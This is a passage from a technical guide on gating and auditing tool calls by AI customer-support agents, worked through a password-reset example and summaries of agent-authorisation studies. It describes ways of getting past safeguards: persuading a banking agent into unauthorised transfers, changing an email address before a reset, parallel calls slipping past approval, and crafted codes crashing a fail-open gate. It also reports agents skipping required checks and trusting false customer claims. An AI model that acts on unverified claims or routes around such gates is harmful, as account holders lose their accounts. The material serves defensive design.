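Under the rule with a time limit, one code still authorises any number of resets for 10 minutes. Using a proof again after it has served its purpose is called a replay. To prevent it, the rule must also require that nobody has reset the account since the verification:

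```text
□ ∀a. ( reset(a) → ◆[0,10 min] verified(a) ∧ ●( ¬reset(a) S verified(a) ) )
```

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", ● means "at the previous event" and S means "since". The second half is true if, up to the event before this reset, there had been a verification of the account and no reset after it. In the program, the set becomes a table of times, and each reset removes the entry it relies on:

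```python
LIMIT = timedelta(minutes=10)
verified = {}             # (conversation, account) -> time of the check

for e in events:
    key = (e.conversation, e.account_id)
    if e.kind == "result" and e.tool == "check_code" and e.valid is True:
        verified[key] = e.time
    elif e.kind == "call" and e.tool == "reset_password":
        checked_at = verified.pop(key, None)
        if checked_at is None:
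            record(e, "no unused verification")
        elif e.time - checked_at > LIMIT:
            record(e, "verification too old")
```

The `pop` function returns an entry and deletes it. The program calls `pop` when the model issues the reset, without waiting for the result. If it waited, two resets in the same response would both pass. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls agents while they work and takes the same precaution by using up one allowance before it sends each call.

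If a reset fails for an innocent reason, such as a fault in the email service, the program still flags Mara's second attempt. An auditor can restore the entry if the result shows that the reset definitely failed. After a timeout it's safer not to, because the reset may have gone through.

Codes, like verifications, must be single-use, because if `check_code` accepts the same code twice, the second check adds a fresh entry to the table. An auditor can look for this by searching all conversations for two successful checks with the same account and code.

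### When the customer changes the request

Customers often change their minds after the agent has verified them. Wang and colleagues built a system that cancels only what the change affects, instead of cancelling everything and starting again or carrying on with the old approvals. It keeps a graph of the user's permissions, the facts tools have returned and the values that depend on them, each with a version number. If a user has booked flights for two passengers and changes the date for one, the system cancels that passenger's flight and keeps the other's. If the new flight costs more than the user's limit, the system asks only about the limit. Just before a call runs, the system checks that none of the versions the call relied on has changed.

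For the reset, the same principle gives these answers:

| Mara's new instruction | Her verification for A-1042 | What the agent still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Send the password to my other address | Still valid | Confirmation that the address was on file before the conversation |
| Reset my home account instead | Still valid, but only for A-1042 | A code for the home account |
| Never mind, I've remembered it | Still valid until it expires | A new request from Mara |

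In the last case, if the agent went ahead with the reset after Mara had told it not to, the program would find a recent, unused verification and pass the call, because her withdrawal is in the transcript but not in the tool-call list. To catch this, an operator has to make the harness log a cancellation, so that the program can delete the verification entry.

Wang and colleagues tested their system with three models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, on the airline and retail tasks of *τ²-Bench*. Across the six combinations of model and domain, the number of tasks with an unsafe change fell from 75 without a safeguard to 8 with the system. They also built artificial cases in which permissions or facts changed before a call ran. When the user answered up to four requests for missing approval, the system safely completed 91.7% of these cases, compared with 37.5% for a version that cancelled all approvals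 after a change. A version that kept using old approvals made unsafe changes in 702 cases.

The artificial cases test the mechanism, so they don't measure how often real customers change their minds. A reset also has much less to preserve than a booking for several passengers. An operator could reasonably ask Mara for a second code whenever she changes the account or the address, which would take her a minute.

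### Running a coded policy beside the agent

A reset rule tests one kind of call. To test an agent on a whole procedure, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrca*, ran a coded version of the policy beside it. They expanded the benchmark a few months later and renamed it *SOPBench* (2025), after the standard operating procedures that companies write for their staff. The agent gets the policy as text. A second system starts with the same tools and data but has the policy as code, so it can work out what the agent should have done. A run passes only if it passes three tests:

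1. Whenever the agent takes an action that needs permission, the code evaluates the conditions for it. If they don't hold, the action is a violation.
2. The final database must match the one that the coded system produced.
3. The agent's calls must fit a graph of prerequisites, in which each action is linked to the checks that have to come before it. A check can have prerequisites of its own.

The third test catches lucky guesses. Suppose the policy allows driving tests only for people aged 16 or over, and the agent books one for a 20-year-old without looking up their age. The condition holds and the database is correct, so only the graph shows that the agent skipped the check.

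The benchmark combines conditions in four ways, which can be nested. The examples in the third column come from its tasks for a department of motor vehicles.

| Type | Requirement | Benchmark example | Password reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One condition | Valid insurance before renewing a vehicle | An emailed code |
| And | All conditions, in any order | At least 16, and passed the knowledge test | An emailed code and a texted code |
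| Or | Any one condition | Account password or social security number | An emailed code or the old password |
| Chain | All conditions, in a fixed order | Has a registered vehicle, then has insurance on it | An emailed code, then a texted code |

The table of verified accounts can handle all four if it stores each kind of proof separately. An "and" requires every entry, an "or" requires at least one, and a chain requires every entry with times in the right order.

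To generate test cases, Li, Huang and colleagues made each condition true or false in turn and had GPT-4o write a matching request and database. They then ran each case to confirm the expected outcome. In many of the cases, therefore, the correct response is to refuse. An agent that never refuses would still score well on a benchmark of honest, eligible customers.

#### Scores then and now

The scores from early 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. On 663 tasks in five domains, GPT-4o passed 69%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% and Llama 3.1 70B 31%. The most common error was departing from the required sequence of calls. When a simulated user kept pressing for a forbidden action in the healthcare tasks, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 82% to 53% and Claude's from 51% to 26%. The expanded version has 167 tools, seven domains and over 900 cases.

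*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 125 of the 134 banking tasks. It left out nine that had a zero pass rate, some of which had faults in the simulator. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 70.4% of the tasks with the benchmark's own policy text, 86.4% when it read the policy rewritten as a program, and 92.8% when it saw only the current step of that program. Almost all the improvement came from refusals. Of the 86 cases that called for a refusal, the model refused correctly in 68.6% with the original text and in all of them with the step-by-step version. Qwen3.7-Plus improved less, from 85.6% to 88.8%. The best of the benchmark's official results, recalculated for the same tasks, was 82.4%, though those runs used a different simulated user and allowed more turns.

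A failed run isn't always a violation. Under the step-by-step version, GPT-4o-mini failed 64 tasks, but in 19 of them it reached the right final state without breaking a condition and failed only the test of the call sequence. This model tended to keep running checks after completing the action. An operator using a graph like this to look for unauthorised calls should count missing checks and ignore extra ones.

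#### Acting before the evidence is complete

More recent evidence suggests that strong models still act too early when they must work out for themselves what to check. In *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an action counts as supported only if the agent had already established every required fact about the right person or object. If the agent reads the amount of one charge and refunds another, the refund is unsupported, even if the amounts are equal.

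Lin and colleagues tested five models, each with two harnesses. In tasks that called for a single action, the agents acted before the evidence was complete in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they acted. With their makers' harnesses, the rate was 39% for Claude Opus 5 and 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models scored over 96% when they only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead. When agents collected all the evidence first, they nearly always acted correctly.

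The agents didn't see the list of required facts, so these rates don't measure policy violations. A support agent whose policy states "check the code first" has an easier job. The results still suggest that an operator should write down each required check rather than rely on the model to infer it.

### The near-miss study

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM Research, introduces a method for finding near-misses, which are skipped checks that comparing final databases can't reveal. The method uses ToolGuard, an IBM system that turns a written policy into guard code for each tool.

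1. The detector finds a mutating call in the record, such as the cancellation of a flight reservation.
2. It runs the guard code for that tool with the call's arguments.
3. The guard code needs certain facts, so it makes read-only calls of its own. To check that a customer booked within the last 24 hours, for instance, it fetches the reservation.
4. For each of these reads, the detector searches the earlier part of the conversation for the same call or another that would have given the same information.
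5. If it finds none, the agent acted without the information it needed. If the final database is nevertheless correct, the run is a near-miss.

The search for equivalents matters because an agent can learn the same fact in several ways. For example, it can get a flight's status from a dedicated tool or from a search that lists all flights on the route.

The researchers ran each of six models four times on each of 50 airline tasks, for 200 runs per model. They used a corrected version of *τ²-Bench* and added two lookup tools that the agents needed for some of the checks. GPT-4.1 played the customer.

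| Model | Runs with a mutating call | Near-misses among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 17.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 8.4% |

Newer models have replaced most of these. The ranking is also uncertain because each rate is based on 8 to 17 near-misses. Qwen's rate is low partly because it made many mutating calls, some of which broke the policy or weren't needed.

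Agents most often skipped the check that a new flight was available before moving a customer to it. In other cases they charged or refunded the payment method on the original reservation without checking that it was still in the customer's account.

#### How accurate the detectors were

To search the history, Rabinovich and colleagues had a model either read the conversation or write search code in advance, which a person could inspect and correct. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, half from Claude Sonnet 4 and half from Kimi-K2.5, and found near-misses in 7% of each model's runs. In the table, precision is the share of flagged runs that were real near-misses, and recall is the share of real near-misses that the detector flagged.

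| Detector | Claude runs: precision | Claude runs: recall | Kimi runs: precision | Kimi runs: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex reading the history | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 reading the history | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The code from GPT-5.1-Codex raised false alarms because it failed to find lookups that were in the record. On the Claude runs it flagged about 34 conversations, of which only 14 were near-misses. This kind of detector reports a violation whenever its search finds nothing, so any bug in the search makes the agent look worse. The reset program has the same weakness and will flag every proper reset if a developer renames `check_code` or customers start verifying themselves through a new tool.

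The researchers used Claude's code for the main results. They chose it using the same 400 runs that produced its perfect score, and nobody labelled the runs of the other four models, so the score is less reassuring than it looks. A person should read a sample of the flagged conversations before an operator relies on such a detector with a new agent.

The method also has a gap that matters for resets, because it establishes whether the agent had looked something up but, by Lin and colleagues' rating, only partly checks that the lookup concerned the right person or object. A search that accepted any successful `check_code` would pass the list in which a thief verified his own account.

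### Whether a skipped check matters if the outcome is right

Near-misses are arguably harmless, since the customer was entitled to what they got and the skipped lookup would only have made them wait. Where the condition for a call is a fact, such as the booking having been made within the last 24 hours, the call was authorised even without the lookup.

Rabinovich and colleagues reply with the example of a clinic that offers discounts to Gold members. A patient asks for an appointment, gives a customer number and adds "I am a Gold member". Nearly all the agents accepted the claim and calculated the price without using the number to look up the membership. That price is correct only if the patient is telling the truth, so a patient who isn't a member can get the discount by sending the same message.

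How much this matters depends on how many customers lie and how often they can try. Suppose an agent skips the code check in one reset out of ten, independently each time. If one request in a thousand comes from a thief, only one request in ten thousand leads to a theft. But a thief who can try ten times has about a 65% chance of success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and once he finds a wording that works, he can share it. The Instagram attackers shared theirs in videos on Telegram.

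The evidence on whether false claims make agents skip checks is mixed. Lin and colleagues removed a decisive record from 43 tasks and had the requester say that someone had already checked it and found it satisfactory. Agents then acted less often than when the requester said nothing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from acting in 23 tasks to 6, and GLM-5.2 from 20 to 10. The claim apparently made these agents more careful. However, an agent that looked for the missing record could notice the conflict with the claim, whereas the agents in the clinic didn't look for the record, which was available.

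The reply is therefore strongest where an agent accepts a claim without looking anything up. An operator can test each near-miss by changing the database so that the customer's claim is false, keeping the customer's words the same, and running the task again. If the agent still goes ahead, skipping the check would let a false claim through. A password reset doesn't need this test, because the policy makes checking the code a condition of the reset.

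## Blocking an unauthorised call before it runs

An audit that finds a reset without a code finds it after the password has changed. A gate applies the same rule earlier, after the model has proposed the call and before the function runs. Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function:

```text
gate(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject
```

The function only reads data, doesn't call a model, and returns the same answer for the same inputs. A harness can run several gates in order, and the first one to reject a call supplies the reason.

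For a reset, the state also has to include facts from the conversation. In the gate below, `state` combines the agent's role, the contacts on file when the conversation began and the codes that `check_code` has accepted.

```python
def reset_gate(tool, args, state):
    if tool != "reset_password":
        return ALLOW                       # no objection from this gate
    account = args["account_id"]
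    if state.role not in MAY_RESET:
        return reject("role_not_permitted")
    if not state.accepted_code(account, args.get("verification_code")):
        return reject("code_required")
    if args["deliver_to"] not in state.contacts(account):
        return reject("address_not_on_file")
    return ALLOW
```

The `accepted_code` function returns true if `check_code` accepted this code for this account in this conversation within the past 10 minutes, the company had sent the code to a contact on file, and no reset has used it yet.

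### A rejected reset, step by step

Suppose Mara asks for a new password and the agent skips the code.

1. The model proposes `reset_password(account_id="A-1042", deliver_to="mara@example.com")`.
2. The harness holds the call and passes it to the gate with the current state.
3. The gate finds no accepted code for A-1042 and returns a rejection.
4. The harness records the proposal and the decision. It doesn't call the function, so the password stays the same.
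5. The harness sends the model a result under the call's identifier:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_02",
  "is_error": true,
  "content": "Not run: code_required. Send a code with send_code, check it with check_code, then call reset_password with it."
}
```

The log now contains a violation that was attempted but not executed. Anyone who replays the log to reconstruct the database has to leave out the rejected call. Reddy and colleagues had to do this before scoring, because the benchmark replays each run's calls on a copy without gates.

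The model may then send Mara a code, check it and propose the reset again, which the gate allows. It may repeat the same call or make up a code, both of which the gate rejects. It may try to get the same result another way, such as by changing the email address on the account. Or it may hand the request to a person.

The agent may also tell Mara that her new password is on its way, and a gate on tool calls can't prevent that. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a gate against attacks on agents, including some that did harm through the agent's reply. In customer service and travel, those attacks succeeded in 41.0% of runs without the gate and 30.2% with it.

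### What to put in the rejection

A message that only says the call was rejected leaves the agent to guess why. Sankar and colleagues compared such a message with one that named the failed rule and gave a hint, using five small Qwen models on *τ²-Bench*. With the bare message, one model made 271 blocked calls while attempting only 141 different actions. Across all five models, the specific message cut blocked calls from 983 to 719. The number of rejected actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 34 to 48, still only 9.1% of those rejected. Many of the others, such as changes to another customer's order, could never have been allowed.

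*MetaPermit* (2026) reports a similar comparison on 70 attack cases with the model MiniMax-M2.7. After a rejection, the agent still completed the user's task in 50.0% of cases with a specific message and 32.5% with a generic one, and no attack succeeded with either type of message.

The argument for a generic message is that rejections can leak information, a problem *Causality Laundering* (2026) examines. The agent may repeat the reason for a rejection to whoever is typing. If the gate returned "address not on file" for one guess and "code required" for another, a thief could try addresses until he found Mara's. The gate above avoids this by checking the code first, so without a valid code every address gets the same message. A good message for a support agent therefore gives the next permitted step and leaves out stored account details.

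The message should also distinguish a rejection from a temporary fault, since retrying the same call is worthwhile only after a temporary fault. Agents don't reliably make this distinction themselves. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), when a temporary error appeared in the tool's result, five of six open models retried the call in at most 37% of cases.

Strong models handle a blocked call well when their instructions name an alternative. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix bugs and publish the result, but withdrew permission to publish to the live system without telling them. In 11 of 12 runs, the agent published to a test system instead, as the instructions allowed. A support agent's prompt could similarly say when to pass a customer to a person. The harness can also force the handover, for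 instance after three identical rejections.

### Whether gates help agents finish their tasks

Blocking a forbidden call can also improve an agent's results. Reddy and colleagues tested this on the 50 airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, where most of gpt-4o-mini's failures had raised no tool error. A rejection gives the agent a warning in such cases, while the database is still intact. Their four gates blocked:

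- cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken ruled out
- baggage changes that removed bags or charged the wrong price
- changes to the number of passengers
- writes to a record that the agent hadn't read in that session

They ran each task five times with the gates and five times without, then repeated the gpt-4o-mini test with 15 new runs per task.

| Model | Runs in each condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
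|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gain for gpt-4o-mini is fairly certain, since it appeared twice. The gates also made that model more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved in all five runs from 8% to 26%. The gain for gpt-5.2 is less certain, because nobody repeated the test and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. Both models have since been replaced by newer ones.

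Most of the improvement came from tasks in which a gate rejected something. On those 26 tasks, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, an increase that could be due to chance.

#### How often each gate was right

The researchers counted a rejection as right if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked call. They included a fifth gate, for restrictions on basic economy tickets, that wasn't in the main test. The last column shows the percentage-point change in success when they removed one of the five gates.

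| Gate | Rejections | Right | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | −2 |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | +4 |

The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 rejections, so it mostly blocked changes that customers were entitled to. The researchers conclude that the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the improvement. It was the only gate whose removal lowered success, but the drop of 2 points is small compared with the gain of 12.4, so the table alone doesn't establish that conclusion. The scoring also slightly favours the gates, because the policy can permit a call that doesn't appear in the reference solution.

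The cancellation gate was most useful when a customer lied, because it checks the booking rather than relying on what the customer says. In one task, the user gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them did so in at most one of 16.

In another task, gpt-4o-mini kept getting the same rejection, never found a permitted alternative, and failed all five runs. gpt-5.2 did worse than before on three tasks in which gates rejected calls.

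#### Where gates made no difference

In the benchmark's retail tasks, the tools already enforce many of the conditions. Success there fell from 40 of 64 runs without gates to 37 with them, a difference that could be chance. The researchers attribute most of the drop to a bug that made one gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a general test of tool use, a gate that checked calls against the schema rejected none of the calls in 200 entries. Success was 52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it.

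Reddy and colleagues list several other limits. They found a positive result in only one domain, and they tested the gates on the same tasks they had seen when writing the rules. They didn't test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well, or how much of the gain came from the rejection messages rather than the blocking. The gates can enforce only rules that code can check from the call and the current state. On eight tasks chosen for this kind of failure, the gain was 30 points, which shows how much the choice of tasks can inflate the measured gain.

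Sankar and colleagues found that a gate did not raise the success rate of their Qwen models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The agents succeeded in 72.7% of runs without a gate, 70.9% with a gate that returned reasons for its rejections and 68.9% with one that didn't. Only the drop to 68.9% was larger than chance would explain. But the agents without a gate made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, and those with one made none. The reason to adopt a gate is therefore to prevent such calls, and any rise in completed tasks is a bonus.

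### Inside the tool, in the harness or in a gateway

The check can run in the tool, in the harness, or in a gateway, which is a separate program that passes calls from the harness to the tools.

| Place | What the check can read | Calls it covers | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the tool | The database and the call's arguments | Every call to that function, whether from an agent, a script or an employee | No access to the conversation |
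| In the harness | The conversation, the tool-call list and usually the database | Calls that this harness runs | Other programs can call the tool directly |
| In a gateway | The call, and any identity or history the harness forwards | Calls from every agent connected to it | Calls that don't go through it |

The tool is the best place to check conditions that depend on the database, such as whether an address is on file. A check there covers every caller, so those conditions don't need a separate gate. The harness is a better place to check the agent's role and what the customer has done in the conversation. An operator should write each condition in only one place, because two versions may disagree, as they did in the retail tasks.

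A harness can use a library as its gate. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one that modifies the model providers' client software, so a developer adds only two lines of code. The library added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all six of them database queries containing "OR". It mainly checks for signs of attack, such as injected database commands. A reset without a code contains no such sign, so the operator would have to add a rule to catch it. Yuan and colleagues also note that the library doesn't cover calls made outside the modified client.

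A gateway suits a company with many agents, since one team can maintain the rules for all of them. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends this arrangement and tells developers to pass the user's identity with each call. The harness must also forward the evidence about codes, or the gateway can check little more than the call's arguments.

### Complete mediation

A gate protects an account only if every call must pass through it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call this principle complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They apply it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal use, and point out that it requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request.

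To apply the principle to resets, an operator has to list every route to a changed password, including calls that aren't named `reset_password`:

- a general account tool with a reset option
- a tool that can send any request or run any database command
- a change of email address, followed by the website's "forgot password" page
- a sub-agent whose harness has no gate
- the console that human staff use
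- a script that contacts the account service directly

The change of address is easy to overlook because each step may pass its own check. A gate that checks one call at a time also misses cases where several calls together exceed a limit. *Before the Tool Call* reports this weakness in its own system, where a series of small transfers could add up to a forbidden amount.

The operator can close most of these routes by controlling the credentials. If only the program that runs the check has permission to change passwords, a password-change call that bypasses that program fails. *Causality Laundering* describes a gateway that is the only connection between the model and the tool server. The gateway runs as a separate process, so the agent can't edit its rules. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, uses the operating system to force an agent's network traffic through a gate. This method doesn't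 cover other channels, such as files shared between programs.

The harness can also run a call that the gate has rejected. In many agent frameworks, a gate rejects a call by raising an error. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) warns that the framework may log the error and run the tool anyway. The log will then show a rejection even though the password was changed. A developer can test for this by making the gate reject every call and confirming that no tool runs.

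### When the gate itself fails

A gate may crash, time out or receive incomplete data. The harness then has to either let the call through (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open, letting a call run if a gate broke, so that a bug couldn't block legitimate work. That was reasonable on a benchmark, where a wrong write harms nobody. The Open Agent Passport, the system described in *Before the Tool Call*, fails closed unless the operator decides otherwise, and it logs that decision. Saltzer and Schroeder also favour refusal by default, because a mistake that refuses access is soon noticed, while one that grants it may go unnoticed in normal use.

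Another reason to fail closed is that an attacker may be able to make the gate fail. If a gate converts each code to a number before looking it up, the code "N/A" raises an error, and a harness that fails open then runs the reset.

If the gate fails closed, customers lose the service whenever it is down. Mara can usually wait an hour for a new password, or talk to a person. Someone who wants to freeze a stolen bank card can't wait, and wrongly freezing a card does less harm than leaving a stolen one active. It makes sense to decide for each tool whether the gate should fail closed.

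Missing data can also make a gate fail open without any error. Take a rule that rejects resets of locked accounts. If the account's record has no `locked` field, a careless program treats the account as unlocked and allows the reset. Sankar and colleagues prevent this by making the absence of errors a condition of its own:

```text
allow  ⇔  at least one permission applies
          and every requirement is met
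          and no prohibition applies
          and every rule was evaluated without an error
```

Because the gate is this strict, it also stops calls when the code that collects facts for the rules is faulty. Such faults caused 72 of the 1,702 stops on *τ²-Bench*.

Under this formula, the gate also rejects calls to any tool that nobody has written a permission for. This protects an operator whose developers add tools without telling the people who maintain the policy. But it can stop legitimate work on the first day, so AWS suggests first running new rules in a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them.

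### When the facts change after the check

A gate's decision may no longer be correct by the time the call runs. Suppose the gate allows a reset of Mara's account at 14:03:00, and a second later someone changes the email address on it. If the reset function then looks up the address itself, it sends the new password to the new address, even though the gate's decision was correct when it was made. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers about a version of it, advising them to be sceptical of any system that stores the result of an authority check.

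The gap between checking a call and running it is usually a fraction of a second, but it can last for hours if a person has to approve the call. Santos-Grueiro found that two popular frameworks, LangChain and OpenHands, run an approved call without checking again whether the approval still holds. He also collected 17 published security notices about three agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed, such as when a script was rewritten. In the other twelve, those facts hadn't changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover.

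He then took three tasks from *τ-bench* and withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change to the database. Without a second check at the moment of the write, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 all made the change in every task and got full marks on the benchmark. The models weren't at fault, since nobody had told them the permission was gone. When a status check showed them that it was, they didn't make the change. The second check blocked every unauthorised change, whatever the model had been told.

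Parallel calls create a similar gap. Khan tested five frameworks that can pause an agent for human approval. All five held the call that needed approval but let another call from the same step go ahead. For example, an agent might ask a supervisor to approve a password reset and change the account's email address in the same step. The supervisor then agrees to send the password to "the address on file", which is now the thief's. With real models running in unmodified frameworks, a call went ahead in this way in 215 of 1,200 runs. On ordinary *τ-bench* tasks, however, models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw had no effect. A gate on every mutating call, not only those that need approval, would catch the change of address.

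#### Ways to close the gap

The most direct remedy is to repeat the check in the same database transaction as the change:

```text
begin transaction
    lock the record for A-1042
    if the code is used or expired, or deliver_to is not on file: stop
    mark the code as used
    change the password
commit
```

The lock makes any other change to the account wait until the reset finishes. This code has to run in the account service, because a gateway can't hold a lock on a database that another program is writing to. That is a strong reason to put the final check inside the tool, even if a gate has already approved the call.

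Sometimes one service records approvals and another changes passwords, so a single transaction can't cover both. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a single-use reservation for the exact call. The password service uses up the reservation as it makes the change. The reservation expires after a short time, but a supervisor who withdraws approval before then can't cancel the reservation.

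*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes merging the tool that checks with the tool that acts. A combined `check_code_and_reset` would remove the agent's delay between the two steps, but the function would still need to run both steps in one transaction.

*Kairos* (2026) lets the agent continue as if an action had succeeded, but holds back the action's effects until a final check. When violations are rare, this can add less overhead than making the agent wait for a check on every call. But if the system later refuses the action, it must tell the agent. Otherwise, an agent that tried to change a password, for example, will carry on as though the password had changed.

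### The Open Agent Passport test

*Before the Tool Call* reports the largest public test of a gate against human attackers. APort, a company that makes such a gate, ran the test as a contest, and its founder wrote the paper. Participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers, with a $5,000 prize for beating the hardest level.

At the easiest level, the policy allowed payments to anyone and set high limits, and the attackers succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts. The model refused to propose a transfer in 202 attempts, and under this policy the gate rejected only 5 of the 586 proposals it received. At the hardest level, the policy was restrictive, and none of 879 attempts succeeded.

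The result is good evidence that the attackers couldn't get around the gate by persuading the model. It's much weaker evidence that the gate can distinguish authorised transfers from unauthorised ones, because the two levels had different policies. The paper describes the hardest level as having "zero capabilities" and a limit of $0, and the gate rejected every proposal there, so a gate that rejected everything would have scored the same. Elsewhere the paper describes that policy as allowing transfers to listed recipients within limits, but it doesn't report whether any legitimate transfer went through. Participants also chose their own levels, so the two groups may have differed.

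A better test for a support agent would apply the same policy to thieves and genuine customers, and count the thefts and the customers wrongly refused.

The gate took a median of 53 milliseconds to decide over 1,000 requests on APort's servers, excluding network travel time. A version that ran on the operator's own machine took 174 milliseconds, mainly because it started a new Python process for each decision. Both delays are short compared with the time a model takes to write a reply.

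### What a formally proved checker guarantees

Tests can miss a gate's bug if it appears only after an unusual series of calls. Shivakumar and colleagues address this with Agenra, a policy language whose checker they wrote in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify proofs about code. When an agent proposes a call, a Python program passes it to the checker. If the checker allows the call, it deducts from any quota and uses up any approval that applies, and then the Python program runs the tool.

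The proofs cover every possible series of calls, under stated assumptions. Applied to a reset, they would guarantee that:

- every call the checker allowed met all the declared rules at that moment
- no permission was used more often than its quota, even if the tool failed
- an approval for one exact call authorised that call once and no other
- an argument that had to come from a particular tool did come from it

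The guarantees depend on several things that the proofs don't establish. Every relevant call must go through the checker, one at a time. The Python program must translate the policy correctly and run exactly the call that the checker approved. Each tool must do only what its declaration lists. In one experiment, a tool that deleted several items at once deleted one more item than its declaration listed, and the checker let the extra deletion through.

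The policy must also contain every rule the operator needs. In the main example, an agent may email Alice the public parts of a private report. The policy required the email's text to come from a tool that removes private details, but didn't require that tool's input to be the report. An attacker's text could therefore pass through the tool and reach Alice, even though the checker enforced the policy exactly as written. Similarly, even a checker proved correct would have approved resets like those in the Instagram takeovers if its policy lacked the condition on addresses.

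#### Changing a policy safely

Widening a permission can make the checker block a call it used to allow. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, the first to delete B and the second to delete A, and the checker always uses the first one that fits. An operator then widens the first permission to cover either item. If the agent deletes A, the checker uses up the widened permission. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time.

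Agenra can prove that a policy change still allows every series of calls that was allowed before. In a test of 51 policy changes that the researchers wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that met this condition and none of the others. A change can meet the condition and still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on emails to Alice from one to two preserved everything that had worked before, but it also allowed a second email that the task was meant to forbid.

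#### Trials with real agents

The researchers also ran agents under attack with an earlier version of the policy. Without a guard, an agent using a Qwen model emailed the private report in 15 of 20 runs, and one using a Hermes model did so in 1 of 20. With Agenra, neither agent sent it, though the attacks still kept the Qwen agent from finishing its task in 15 of 20 runs. The researchers' simpler, handwritten guard, which had no proofs, also stopped all of these emails.

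## Writing the rules and measuring their errors

A checker applies its rules as written, so a mistake in one rule produces the same wrong verdict for every tool call it affects. Some mistakes start in the policy, where a sentence that trained staff understand may leave open questions that code has to settle. A person or a model may also mistranslate a clear sentence into code. In either case, the operator needs to know how often the finished rule gives the wrong verdict.

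### From a sentence to a rule

Suppose Mara's company has the policy "reset a password only after the customer has confirmed a code sent to a contact on file". Most of its phrases are ambiguous.

| Phrase | Question | Answer in the rule below |
|---|---|---|
| "reset a password" | Does sending a reset link count? | Yes |
| "only after" | How long after? | Up to 10 minutes |
| "the customer" | The account's owner, or whoever is in the chat? | Whoever is in the chat, because the harness can't see who is typing |
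| "has confirmed" | Is it enough to say that the code arrived? | No, `check_code` must accept the digits |
| "a code" | Can it be a used code, or one for another account? | No |
| "a contact" | Email only? | Any email address or phone number |
| "on file" | Since when? | Since before the conversation began |

The person responsible for the policy should settle these questions, not a programmer alone, because some of the answers change who can get into an account. That person should also add the answers to the text that the agent reads. Otherwise a checker with a 10-minute limit will flag an agent for breaking a limit that nobody told it about.

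With those answers, the rule is short:

```python
def code_confirmed(reset, checks, contacts):
    return any(
        c.valid is True
        and c.account_id == reset.account_id
        and c.sent_to in contacts
        and not c.used
        and c.time < reset.time <= c.time + LIMIT
        for c in checks
    )
```

Here `checks` holds the results of the conversation's `check_code` calls, with each code's destination added from the issuing record. `contacts` holds the account's contacts on file when the conversation began. The sentence doesn't cover where the new password goes, so the condition on `deliver_to` needs a separate rule.

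Four test cases for the rule might be:

| Test | Code that `check_code` accepted at 14:01 | Reset at 14:03 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual case | For A-1042, emailed to Mara's address on file | A-1042 | Allow |
| Permitted variation | For A-1042, texted to her phone number on file | A-1042 | Allow |
| New address | For A-1042, emailed to an address added during the conversation | A-1042 | Reject |
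| Other account | For Mara's work account, emailed to the same address on file | A-1042 | Reject |

The two "allow" cases are necessary because a rule that rejects every reset would pass the other two. The last test uses Mara's own work account because a test with a thief's account wouldn't reveal whether the programmer had forgotten the line about accounts. A thief's code would have gone to an address that isn't on Mara's file, so the rule would reject the reset even without that line.

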